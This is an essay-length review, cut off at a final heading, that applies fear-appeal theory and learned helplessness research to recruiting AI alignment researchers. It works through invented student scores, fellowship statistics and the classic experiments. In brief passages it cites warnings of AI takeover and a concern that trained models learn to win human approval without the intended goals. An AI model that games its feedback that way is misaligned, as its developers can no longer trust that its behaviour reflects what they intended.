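# Fear, perceived efficacy and disengagement: threat psychology applied to recruiting AI alignment researchers

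## The prediction and the people it is applied to

Psychologists who study warnings predict that people who see a grave danger and no effective way to reduce it will tend to avoid the subject instead of acting. The prediction comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages, such as those in anti-smoking campaigns, that try to persuade people by describing the harm that will follow if they do not act. Most of this research draws on two theories: protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, and the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Researchers in a separate tradition study learned helplessness, the passivity that people and animals can show after harm they could not control.

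These ideas can be applied to AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of the people calling for recruits to the field also say that AI may soon kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. The theories predict avoidance in a student who believes both statements. It is harder to say whether such students do turn away, partly because they differ from the people health psychologists usually study.

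Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, illustrates the prediction with skin cancer. A person who feels at risk and trusts sunscreen resolves to wear it at the beach. Another feels equally at risk but thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help, and decides not to think about skin cancer because "it scares me too much". Witte calls the first response danger control, because the person acts to reduce the threat, and the second fear control, because the person reduces only the fear. Denying the danger and dismissing the warning as manipulation also count as fear control.

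### Four beliefs and one statistic

The prediction depends on four beliefs. *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter (Worthington, 2021), explains them using the example of a message that warns of icy pavements on a university campus and recommends ice cleats. The same beliefs apply to a machine-learning student who hears the case for alignment research.

| Belief | Meaning | Icy campus | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
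| Severity | How bad a person thinks the harm would be | A fall could kill me | Losing control of advanced AI could end humanity |
| Susceptibility | How likely a person thinks the harm is to reach them | I walk on ice every day in Alaska (a student in Florida does not) | It will probably happen in my lifetime |
| Response efficacy | The belief that the recommended action would reduce the harm | Cleats prevent falls | Alignment research makes a loss of control less likely |
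| Self-efficacy | The belief that one is able to carry out the action | I can find and afford cleats | I could learn the field, get a post and do useful work |

Severity and susceptibility together make up perceived threat. An efficacy message is the part of a warning meant to convince the audience that the action works or that they can do it. According to Worthington, both kinds of efficacy must be high. A student who thinks cleats are useless, or who cannot afford them, will reject the warning. In alignment, someone can easily hold one of these beliefs without the other. A gifted mathematician may be sure of getting a post but doubt that any research will help, while a less confident classmate may believe the research will help but expect never to be hired. Evidence of technical progress might sway the mathematician but would do little for the classmate, who needs a course or a mentor.

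The prediction covers only people who accept the threat. Those who don't accept it will not respond. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US agencies announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public did little, because most people thought the danger was slight or only affected others. Similarly, a student who hears about AI risk and goes back to other work may be avoiding the subject out of fear or may be unconvinced. The two look the same from outside, so an observer has to measure the student's beliefs as well as behavior to tell them apart.

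Researchers who test these ideas often report an effect size, *d*. It is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average):

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and tutored pupils average 65 while others average 60, then *d* is 0.5. Now suppose students rate their willingness to apply for an alignment research fellowship on a seven-point scale, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If students who read a warning with an efficacy message average 4.3, and those who read the warning alone average 4.0, then *d* is 0.2.

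A small increase in average willingness can matter for a rare behaviour, though it is nearly negligible for a common one. Suppose that willingness follows a bell curve and that only the most willing 5% of readers of the plain warning apply. Shifting the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations raises the share who apply to about 7.4%, an increase of nearly half. This estimate holds only if people's stated willingness tracks what they go on to do.

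The sign of *d* matters as well as its size. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short summary of Witte's theory for health communicators, warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Strictly, a backfire means that people who got the warning do less of the recommended action than people who got none. A warning without an efficacy message could be less effective than one with it and still leave people readier to act than no warning would. A recruiter with nothing encouraging to say should therefore still give the warning if it is only less effective, but not if it backfires.

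### Alignment research and its most pessimistic advocates

Alignment researchers work on the gap between what AI developers want and what their training methods produce. Developers train a modern system, a neural network, by rewarding outputs that score well rather than by writing its goals by hand, so the system may learn to score well without having the goal behind the scoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places the work on a spectrum. At the empirical end, researchers run experiments on current models to find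 dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it, while at the theoretical end they use mathematics to work out what properties a future system would need to be safe.

Some advocates think the alignment problem is both lethal and nearly unsolvable in the time available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this view early and starkly in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky argues that people would not survive the first serious failure with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. He thinks tests on weaker systems offer limited help, because many of the faults that matter will not show up until a system is already dangerous. He does think people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the odds of aligning a superintelligence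 built in the next decade at "extraordinarily low". It says that even a well-funded crash programme would be unlikely to find a solution, and recommends a worldwide halt to development.

That recommendation complicates the psychology because response efficacy is specific to an action. A reader of *The Problem* could reasonably decide that technical research is close to hopeless but that campaigning for a halt is worthwhile. If the reader then leaves research for politics, the field loses a researcher, but the reader has not avoided the threat. The pessimists also don't tell people to give up. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) offered readers free copies of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a post of the same name marking a year since its publication, writing "we need all hands on deck".

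Grave warnings now come from well beyond MIRI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and heads the Alignment Research Center, gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened with what he called the most important sentence, "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which is a direct statement of susceptibility.

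Days later Christiano gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out the solution themselves. Someone who hears both the lecture and the interview gets a message of high threat and low response efficacy from the same expert in the same month. According to Wells, Christiano also hoped that governments would sharply slow AI development, which a listener cannot do alone.

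### From hearing the case to staying in the work

A prospective alignment researcher is a student, engineer or scientist who could take up technical alignment work but has not yet committed to it. Such a person first hears the case for this work, perhaps from a video, a book or a friend, and then reads about it. They may go on to take an introductory course, apply to a mentored research fellowship, get a job and decide to stay in it. Disengagement means ceasing to read about, apply for or do the work, for any reason, and it can happen at any point along this path.

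People stall or drop out of the AI safety talent pipeline for different reasons at different stages. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes early losses among people who become interested but never learn where to read more or whom to ask, and among newcomers who find the technical language of online forums intimidating. Later, rejection discourages some people from applying again, while others move from one fellowship to the next because permanent jobs are hard to get.

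*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring documents, puts the acceptance rate of many technical AI safety fellowships below 3%, even though its author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such programmes in 2026. Participants often stay in the field. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, says that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though the share may be lower at less prestigious programmes.

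Witte's model describes how a person takes in a warning and accepts or rejects it, so it applies most naturally to the start of this path. Worthington notes that someone may accept the warning about ice, intend to buy cleats and never do so, and that acceptance predicts behaviour best when the behaviour is specific and the belief steady. "Wear cleats whenever you walk outside this winter" describes a specific behaviour, whereas working on alignment involves many decisions over several years, during which a person's view of the risk may change many times.

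By the later steps, the original warning also has much less influence on efficacy beliefs. Applicants judge their self-efficacy from rejection letters, and working researchers judge response efficacy from whether their experiments produce useful results. Someone who takes an ordinary software job after being rejected by three programmes may fear AI as much as ever and think about it just as often. Fear control describes this person poorly. Learned helplessness may fit better because it concerns repeated effort without effect, though the person may also just need a salary.

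A comment beneath the forum post on talent pipelines describes how its writer became involved in AI safety without being prompted by a warning. The commenter, an experienced grantmaker, had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years before applying unsuccessfully for a well-paid vacancy advertised on LinkedIn. A former classmate at the organisation had meanwhile sent encouragement and links to career advice. The commenter went on to complete a course, and thought this would have been very unlikely without the classmate's help. Information about what to do and a sense of being able to do it moved this recruit, though this is one person's story and the vacancy was in grantmaking, not research.

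### How a recruit differs from the audience of a health warning

The recommended action is a career, whereas sunscreen costs little and takes a minute to apply. 80,000 Hours says that some people can apply for alignment posts at once and that others may need several years to build the skills. *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* (2026), based on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the wider field, reports that most had spent hundreds of hours trying. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs, and one went through an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months. People can decline something this demanding without being afraid. Self-efficacy also means something different here, because taking a research post, unlike buying sunscreen, depends on somebody offering one.

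The action also protects everyone, and the person who takes it gets no extra protection. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer, but a student who becomes an alignment researcher faces the same danger from AI as a classmate who joins a bank, and both benefit equally if other researchers succeed. Self-protection, the motive on which health warnings mostly rely, therefore gives the student little reason to be the one who acts. Concern for other people may be a reason, but the sunscreen example doesn't show how strong it is. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* is a closer precedent because it applied Witte's model to a duty that serves the public, but those workers already held the jobs in question.

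Finally, experts do not know whether alignment research will succeed. Health psychologists can usually treat low response efficacy as a misunderstanding and correct it with facts, such as the evidence that sunscreen helps prevent skin cancer. 80,000 Hours, which recommends alignment research as a career, calls the problem "moderately tractable" and says it is highly uncertain even of that. It also tells readers to expect that, whatever work they choose, some colleagues will think it useless and some may think it increases the danger. A student who doubts that alignment research will work may therefore have understood the experts correctly.

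### The kinds of evidence

A direct test would randomly assign prospective alignment researchers to receive a warning, a warning with an efficacy message, or neither. The experimenters would then count how many applied, how many found work and how many were still in that work years later. There is little evidence of this kind, and most of the available evidence comes from research on related questions.

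Experiments on health warnings are the most numerous and the best at isolating cause and effect, but they mostly study small actions that protect the person who takes them. Laboratory studies of learned helplessness isolate the effect of having no control, but in settings very unlike a research career. Experiments on warnings about climate change and AI are closer in subject because one person's effort cannot solve either problem, though most participants are members of the public. Studies of AI researchers and students cover the right people but tend to record attitudes instead of career decisions. Surveys and first-hand accounts from people already in AI safety are relevant to the later steps, but they seldom include anyone who heard the case once and never came back to it.

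## How the two main fear appeal theories predict avoidance

### Defensive avoidance and the two kinds of control

The idea that a frightening warning can drive people away from its subject goes back to an experiment with 200 Connecticut high-school students, published in 1953 by the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach and summarised soon afterwards in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. Three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated talk on dental hygiene. All three versions contained the same facts and advice, but the strong one dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described the same dangers in a factual tone, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. A control group heard a talk on the human eye. The students answered questionnaires a week before the talk, just after it and a week later.

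All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version found it more interesting and of higher quality, but also disliked it more and complained more about its content. A week later, the minimal group had followed the advice most, while the strong group's dental habits had not changed significantly.

Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong version left students tense and that its advice did not fully relieve the tension, so the students relieved it by ignoring or playing down the threat. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists forgetting the message, losing interest and denying the danger among its signs. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because Janis and Feshbach varied how much fear they aroused but gave every group the same advice.

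Other researchers soon found the opposite. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues had more success persuading Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a high-fear message than with a moderate one, according to *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*. Janis responded with a theory that allowed for both results. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) describes it as an upside-down U. People with little fear see no need to change, people with moderate fear look for a way to be safe, and people with intense fear become preoccupied and defensive. Janis thought that the best level of fear depended on the message, the situation and the person. Researchers could therefore explain either result by placing the audience on the rising side of the curve if more fear helped, or on the falling side if it hurt.

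Leventhal proposed in 1970 that a warning sets off two processes at once, danger control and fear control, which Witte later illustrated with sunscreen. Leventhal expected frightening messages to persuade more often than not, but allowed that fear control could interfere, without specifying when it would. Boster and Mongeau concluded that the theory was compatible with every possible result of a fear appeal experiment, and so had little scientific value.

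### Protection motivation theory in 1975 and 1983

Ronald Rogers had made a similar complaint in 1975 and offered a more exact alternative. Instead of asking how much fear a message arouses, Rogers asked what it leads people to believe. The original theory, set out in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, uses three of the four beliefs described earlier and leaves out self-efficacy. Rogers multiplied them:

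protection motivation = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

Protection motivation is a person's readiness to take the protective step, much like an intention. Because the beliefs that produce it are multiplied together, motivation is zero if any one of them is zero. A student who thinks that alignment research has no chance of working has a response efficacy of zero, so greater danger cannot raise the student's motivation.

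This formula predicts inaction but not avoidance. The result is zero both for the hopeless student and for a student who thinks there is no danger, so the 1975 theory does not explain why the hopeless student would change the subject when AI comes up at dinner.

Rogers and James Maddux then tested self-efficacy as a fourth belief. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 undergraduate smokers invented essays about smoking. The essays varied in how likely and how serious they made the health damage sound, how much quitting would help, and how capable the reader was of quitting. Self-efficacy affected the students' intentions directly and also changed the effects of other beliefs. In the same year Rogers published a revised theory that included self-efficacy and grouped the beliefs into two judgements:

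threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of acting

This version is much better suited to a career decision because it includes rewards and costs that have nothing to do with fear. For a software engineer thinking about alignment research, the rewards of staying in their current job might include a good salary and colleagues they like, while the costs of switching might include two years of retraining and a run of short contracts.

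Rogers revised the theory so that beliefs within each appraisal add up, rather than everything being multiplied together. Strong self-efficacy can therefore partly make up for doubts about whether the action works. The two appraisals interact. A greater threat makes people more willing to act when coping appraisal is high, but makes no difference or makes them less willing when it is low.

The revised theory also includes avoidance. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, describe "maladaptive coping", which includes distraction, denial and suppressing emotions. These responses relieve distress about a threat without reducing the threat, and people who doubt that the recommended action works may be more inclined to use them. People who find relief this way are then less motivated to take the action.

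Hundreds of studies have used the theory, but few have tested its prediction about avoidance. Balla and Hagger find that most studies examine only how each belief on its own relates to intention. Some studies that looked for an interaction between threat and coping found one and others did not, and very few measured whether avoidance gets in the way of action.

### Witte's model, step by step

Witte thought that Rogers had explained why warnings work but not why they fail. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) combined Leventhal's two processes with the beliefs in Rogers's theory and tried to state when each process would dominate. The result was the extended parallel process model.

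1. A person hears a warning and judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, the person thinks no further about it and does nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, the person becomes frightened and judges whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If the warning says nothing about this, they rely on experience and existing beliefs.
3. If efficacy seems greater than the threat, danger control dominates. The person accepts the warning and forms a plan.
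4. If the threat seems greater than efficacy, fear control dominates. The person avoids the subject or rejects the warning.

According to Witte, threat determines how strong the response is, and efficacy determines what kind it is. The model therefore predicts that, among people without hope, those who are terrified will avoid the subject more determinedly than those who are mildly worried. Step 2 matters for alignment because many warnings about AI describe the danger at length and the remedies briefly. Two listeners could respond to the same talk in opposite ways if only one of them already knows of a promising research programme.

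The critical point is where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Witte's 1995 chapter describes what happens as a threat grows while efficacy stays fixed. People with high efficacy never reach the critical point, so each increase in threat makes them more willing to act. People with low efficacy reach it at once and reject the message. Those in between become more willing to act up to a moderate level of threat, after which the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. The model therefore predicts a version of Janis's upside-down U, but only for people with moderate efficacy.

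Witte also expected many people to be in one state or the other before a campaign reaches them. For people already controlling their fear, the advice is to talk only about solutions and not mention the threat. If a student has spent a month reading grim essays about AI, a recruiter following this advice would offer a reading group or a small research project instead of more essays.

The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) points out that Witte's model differs greatly from Rogers's because it weighs only threat against efficacy and doesn't treat rewards and costs as separate factors. Rogers's theory easily accounts for someone who accepts the danger and trusts the solution but turns it down because the pay is poor, but Witte's doesn't obviously do so unless the person describes the poor pay as a reason they cannot act.

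### The diagnostic scale

To find out which process dominates in an audience, Witte proposed a subtraction:

discriminating value = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

People rate their agreement with statements about each belief, usually from 1 to 7. For example, a skin-cancer questionnaire from the University of Dundee measures susceptibility with the statement "It is possible that I will develop skin cancer" and self-efficacy by asking whether the person is able to use sunscreen. The researcher adds up the threat ratings and the efficacy ratings separately, then subtracts the threat total from the efficacy total. In Witte's hypothetical example about AIDS and condoms, a person with a threat total of 22 and an efficacy total of 7 scores −15, which indicates fear control. A person with the same threat total but an efficacy total of 23 scores +1, which indicates danger control. According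 to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, if the score is positive, campaign messages can raise the threat as long as they also support efficacy. If it is negative, they should address only efficacy.

Witte tried the scale in two small studies of students who had read an AIDS prevention message. In the first, with 40 students, those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms and were less inclined to avoid the subject, but their intentions were not reliably different. In the second, with 146 students, attitudes again differed, but intentions were almost identical, at 5.68 for the positive group and 5.64 for the negative. The positive group reported somewhat more condom use six weeks later, but the difference could easily have been chance. Contrary to the prediction, they also dismissed the message as exaggerated or boring slightly more than the negative group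 did. Witte called the statistical support weak and asked readers to treat the studies as pilots.

Witte's scoring method in these studies creates a further problem. Before subtracting, Witte standardised both totals, expressing each person's total as a distance from the group average. Standardised scores average zero across a group, so the differences between them do too. Some people must then score below zero however hopeful the group is, and the split is often near half and half. It was 20 to 19 in the first study and 78 to 67 in the second. A negative score means that a person has less efficacy relative to threat than others in the sample, not that their fear has overtaken their hope.

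### Three students

The invented scores below make the differences between the theories easier to see. Three machine-learning students have heard the case for alignment research and rated each belief from 0 (not at all) to 6 (completely). Asha is unworried, Ben is worried and hopeful, and Carla is worried and hopeless. Like the gifted mathematician described earlier, Carla is sure she could do the work and equally sure that it would not help.

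| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Susceptibility | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Response efficacy | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-efficacy | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Rewards of carrying on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Costs of acting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Rogers 1975:** severity × susceptibility × response efficacy | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| **Rogers 1983:** threat appraisal | −1 | 7 | 7 |
| **Rogers 1983:** coping appraisal | 5 | 7 | 2 |
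| **Witte's scale:** efficacy − threat | 9 − 2 = +7 | 11 − 10 = +1 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

All the theories predict that Ben is the most likely to apply for a fellowship, but their predictions differ if he becomes more frightened. Suppose he attends a lecture like Christiano's in Toronto and leaves certain that AI will kill him, raising his susceptibility from 4 to 6. His threat total is now 12 and his efficacy total is 11, so his score on Witte's scale falls to −1. This is past the critical point, so Witte's theory predicts that he will start to avoid the subject. On Rogers's 1983 theory, his threat appraisal rises from 7 to 9 while his coping appraisal stays high, so he would become keener to apply.

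An experimenter could test this by giving moderately hopeful students warnings that range from mild to severe, with the same information about what they can do. If applications kept rising with the severity of the warning, that would count against Witte's account of people with moderate perceived efficacy. If applications rose and then fell, that would count against Rogers's theory.

The theories also differ on Carla. The 1975 formula gives her the same score as Asha, so it predicts that neither will apply, and it gives no reason to expect Carla to avoid the topic. On the 1983 theory, frightening her further will not help and may make her less willing to apply, and she may turn to distraction. Witte's model makes the strongest prediction, that Carla will stop reading about AI risk, decide that the researchers are exaggerating, or get angry with the friend who keeps sending her articles.

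If students like Carla kept reading about AI, still rated the danger as grave and calmly took jobs elsewhere, Witte's prediction would be wrong and the 1975 formula would have predicted their behavior well. Their choice might then be explained without fear, by their judging the research not worth their time. If students like Carla applied as often as students like Ben, that would be evidence against every version of the theory, unless they had some other reason to apply, such as finding the mathematics interesting.

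Witte's model predicts that Asha will do nothing and show no particular sign of avoidance, because she never gets past the model's first step. If students like her were as quick to deny or avoid the subject as students like Carla, that would count against the model. However, her score on the diagnostic scale is +7, the highest of the three, which would place her firmly in danger control even though she sees almost no danger. The scale makes sense only for people who already feel threatened, so a researcher has to check the threat total before subtracting it.

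The theories also treat costs differently. If Ben has to support his parents and his costs rise from 4 to 6, his coping appraisal drops from 7 to 5, and Rogers's 1983 theory predicts that he will be less willing to apply. His score on Witte's scale stays at +1. Because changing career is so expensive, Rogers's theory is the more natural starting point for predicting who applies. Witte's model is more useful for predicting who stops listening.

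### Objections and replies

Lucy Popova reviewed research on Witte's model in 2012 and found that none of its twelve propositions had unequivocal support and that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them. Some of the difficulty comes from the model's design, beginning with the critical point.

Nobody can say in advance where the critical point lies. Witte writes in her chapter that it probably depends on the topic, the population and the individual, and that earlier research had not explored it. Ben's +1 may therefore mean nothing. If a point of response efficacy counts for twice as much as a point of severity in his mind, he is far from giving up. Defenders of the model usually say that it can be useful without an exact threshold, because it still implies that a strong threat should do more good, or less harm, in people with high efficacy than in people with low efficacy. Researchers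 can test that by comparing groups, as many of the experiments on health warnings do. But Rogers's theory makes this weaker prediction too, so dropping the threshold removes much of what distinguishes the two theories. A recruiter also can't use the weaker prediction to tell whether a particular talk is too frightening.

Popova also objected to the subtraction because it records only the difference between efficacy and threat, not their levels. Someone who rates everything at 6 and someone who rates everything at 1 both score zero. Gould, Watt and colleagues (2015), in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, surveyed 121 smokers in New South Wales. The scale put 102 of them (84%) in fear control, yet 63 of those 102 had a high intention to quit.

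Gould and colleagues also reported that smokers with negative scores had a *greater* intention to quit, which they called paradoxical, but their own counts show the opposite. Across the whole sample, 80 smokers had a high intention to quit, so 17 of the 19 with positive scores must have had one. That is 89%, compared with 62% of those with negative scores, and the difference is in the direction Witte predicted. (Calculating the test statistic from these counts gives 5.49, the figure in the paper.) The scale put the two groups in the right order, but it failed as a diagnosis because most of the people it labelled as too frightened to act wanted to quit.

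Popova suggests instead sorting people into four groups by whether threat and efficacy are each high or low. Gould and colleagues tried this too. The 54 smokers who were high on both were especially likely to intend to quit, as both theories predict. The 39 with high threat and low efficacy, who correspond to Carla, should have shown the most denial and avoidance, but they showed no significant excess. Only the 19 smokers who were low on both did, with 15 of them having high fear control scores, whereas Witte's model predicts indifference in that group. A single survey of this size can't settle much, and because it measured everything at once, it can't show whether doubt led to avoidance or the reverse. The result still counts against the prediction that matters most here, that people with high threat and low efficacy will be the most avoidant.

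A related complaint is that researchers seldom measure fear, even though Witte wanted to put it back into the theory. The diagnostic scale has no fear item. Many experimenters vary how frightening a message is and assume that the audience's fear varies with it, but Boster and Mongeau found an average correlation of only 0.36 between the two across 40 studies. Avoidance is even harder to measure because, as Witte observed, people who are defensively avoiding a threat won't know it, so asking them is of little use. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) measured denial and the suppression of thoughts in 230 people taking an online health course, but left out avoidance because an online survey can hardly capture it. A survey about AI risk would have the same problem, since the students who most want to avoid the subject are the least likely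 to open the survey.

Researchers can get around some of this. Witte checked the questionnaire measures against a memory test and a task in which people listed their thoughts. An experimenter could also record whether students open a follow-up email or choose to read about something else. In the study by Moussaoui and colleagues, people with higher perceived efficacy suppressed thoughts about disease less but denied the information more, and only suppression was associated with a weaker intention to change. If denial and suppression differ this much, it may be a mistake to treat both as signs of a single process called fear control.

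Without a measure of fear, researchers can also easily mistake disagreement for defensiveness. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a focus group study, counted a comment as fear control if the speaker denied that the warning was valid, said it would have no effect, argued against it or questioned its source's credibility. By that standard, a student who wrote a careful rebuttal of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, or correctly pointed out that a statistic was wrong, would be controlling fear. A defender of the model could reasonably reply that these responses count only when the person is also frightened, but then the researcher has to show that the person is frightened.

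Even the role of fear is not settled. Witte argued in 1992 that fear leads people to reject a message, while beliefs about threat and efficacy lead them to accept it. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) was designed to test the danger control half of Witte's model on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. It predicted that fear would make people more likely to intend to keep their distance. Both claims can hold if fear also makes the threat seem larger, which then pushes people who believe they can reduce it towards action. But the theory would then fit both a frightened person who acts and a frightened person who refuses.

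The most damaging criticism is that the model can explain almost any result afterwards. If a warning works, the audience's efficacy must have exceeded the threat. If it backfires, the threat must have exceeded their efficacy, and if nothing happens, they can't have felt threatened. Researchers do reason this way. When Gould and colleagues found avoidance among smokers with low threat scores, they suggested that the threat had been high enough to cause it after all. When Witte found that it was the danger control group that dismissed the AIDS message, Witte suggested that people who are already protecting themselves may feel free to play down further warnings. Either suggestion could be right. But if people who feel little threat may still avoid a warning, and people with high efficacy may still dismiss it, it is hard to name a result that would count against the model.

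Witte's model can be defended against this charge better than Leventhal's could, because it names beliefs that a researcher can measure or change beforehand. The study of social distancing stated its predictions as separate hypotheses and followed people over time. An equivalent study of students would record their beliefs about AI before the warning, state which combinations of scores should lead to avoidance, and then measure both their fear and whether they applied. Researchers could then use evidence collected before anyone knew what Carla had done to judge whether she was avoiding the subject, had lost interest or had taken a better offer.

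## Learned helplessness: what the experiments showed and how the theory changed

Rogers and Witte tried to explain how people respond to news of a danger. Research on learned helplessness began with animals that had experienced danger and found that nothing they did made a difference. The theory may therefore describe a researcher whose projects have repeatedly failed better than a student who has just read a frightening essay.

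### The 1967 experiments

According to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania first saw the effect by accident. They had given dogs shocks paired with a tone, and then found that most of the dogs failed to learn a simple way to escape shock in a different apparatus.

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) dropped the tone and studied the shocks alone. They strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them shocks they could neither avoid nor stop. A day later they put each dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial ended. One of eight dogs with no earlier shocks never escaped in ten trials,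 compared with three, four and five dogs in three groups of eight that had received different schedules of inescapable shock.

Dogs new to shock barked, ran and jumped until they got over the barrier. Dogs that had been shocked before began in the same way but soon fell silent and waited for the shock to stop. Some jumped over once and ended the shock, but then went back to enduring it. They were physically able to jump, since some crossed the barrier between trials or at the end of the session to get out of the box.

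Overmier and Seligman tested two simpler explanations. If the dogs had just got used to shock, a stronger one should have roused them, but raising the current by about 40% made no significant difference. If they had learned some movement in the hammock that later got in the way of jumping, dogs that couldn't move should have been unaffected. Overmier and Seligman paralysed eight dogs with curare during the inescapable shocks, and three still never escaped in the box the next day. All eight dogs that were paralysed but not shocked escaped at least once.

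This left open whether the cause was the shock or the lack of control over it. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) separated the two with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. The third group got no shocks. All 24 dogs then had ten trials in the box.

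| Earlier treatment | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 0 of 8 | 2.6 |
| Matched shocks the dog could not stop | 6 of 8 | 7.3 |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.3 |

Pain alone can't explain these results, because the dogs with control had received as much of it as the dogs without control, yet escaped about as well as dogs that had received none. One weakness is that Seligman and Maier discarded two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which might have removed slow learners from the group with control. They later tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally.

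In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received any inescapable shocks. These dogs kept pressing the useless panels more than other dogs did, and they later escaped normally. Seligman and Maier also gave some dogs uncontrollable shocks in the box beforehand, which did not protect them, so the protection came from having had control rather than from familiarity with the box. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that stopped the shock, after which the dogs escaped more often.

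The effect was often short-lived. When Overmier and Seligman waited 48 hours before testing the dogs in the box, they behaved as if nothing had happened. In *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats*, Maier, Coon and colleagues found that escape problems in rats also faded within 48 hours. But five of Seligman and Maier's six most passive dogs still failed every trial a week later. These dogs had already failed in the box, which may have renewed the effect. We would need a similar explanation for a researcher who stays discouraged for a year.

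### What the dogs were thought to have learned

Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. This can be written as a subtraction of two probabilities:

control over an outcome = P(outcome if I act) − P(outcome if I don't)

An outcome is uncontrollable when it is equally likely whatever the animal does. A dog that has learned in the hammock that it can't control the shocks expects the same in the box. It therefore has less reason to try to escape, and if it does jump and the shock stops, it is slower to learn that jumping stopped the shock.

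A small amount of control is hard to detect, as fellowship applications show. Suppose an applicant has a 3% chance at each programme, roughly the acceptance rate mentioned earlier for the most competitive ones, and the decisions are independent. The applicant has some control, because not applying gives no chance of a place. But the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so most people who apply ten times will have the same experience as someone with no chance at all.

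### Students, noise and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the three-group design with 96 psychology students at the University of Portland. Two of the groups heard 30 bursts of a loud tone and were told that they could do something to stop it. Pressing a button stopped the tone for one group but not for the other. All the students then tried a new device, on which sliding a knob to the correct side stopped the tone. Students who had been unable to stop the earlier tone failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those who had been able to and 11% for the third group, which had skipped the first stage.

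Unlike Seligman and Maier, who had matched the length of the shocks across groups, Hiroto did not match the length of the noise. Students without control heard five seconds on each trial and students with control heard an average of 1.4 seconds, so some of the difference between the groups could be due to the extra noise. Hiroto thought this unlikely because the two groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant.

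Students' beliefs about control also mattered. Hiroto had chosen students who scored unusually high or low on a questionnaire about whether people's own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them. Those who credited outside forces were slower to respond to the new device. Students told that the task was a guessing game were also slower than those told that it depended on skill.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave some students unsolvable problems, which are more like a research project than inescapable noise is. These students later did worse both at solving anagrams and at escaping noise, so the effect of failing at a mental task had carried over to one that needed only a hand movement.

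### How people explain their failures

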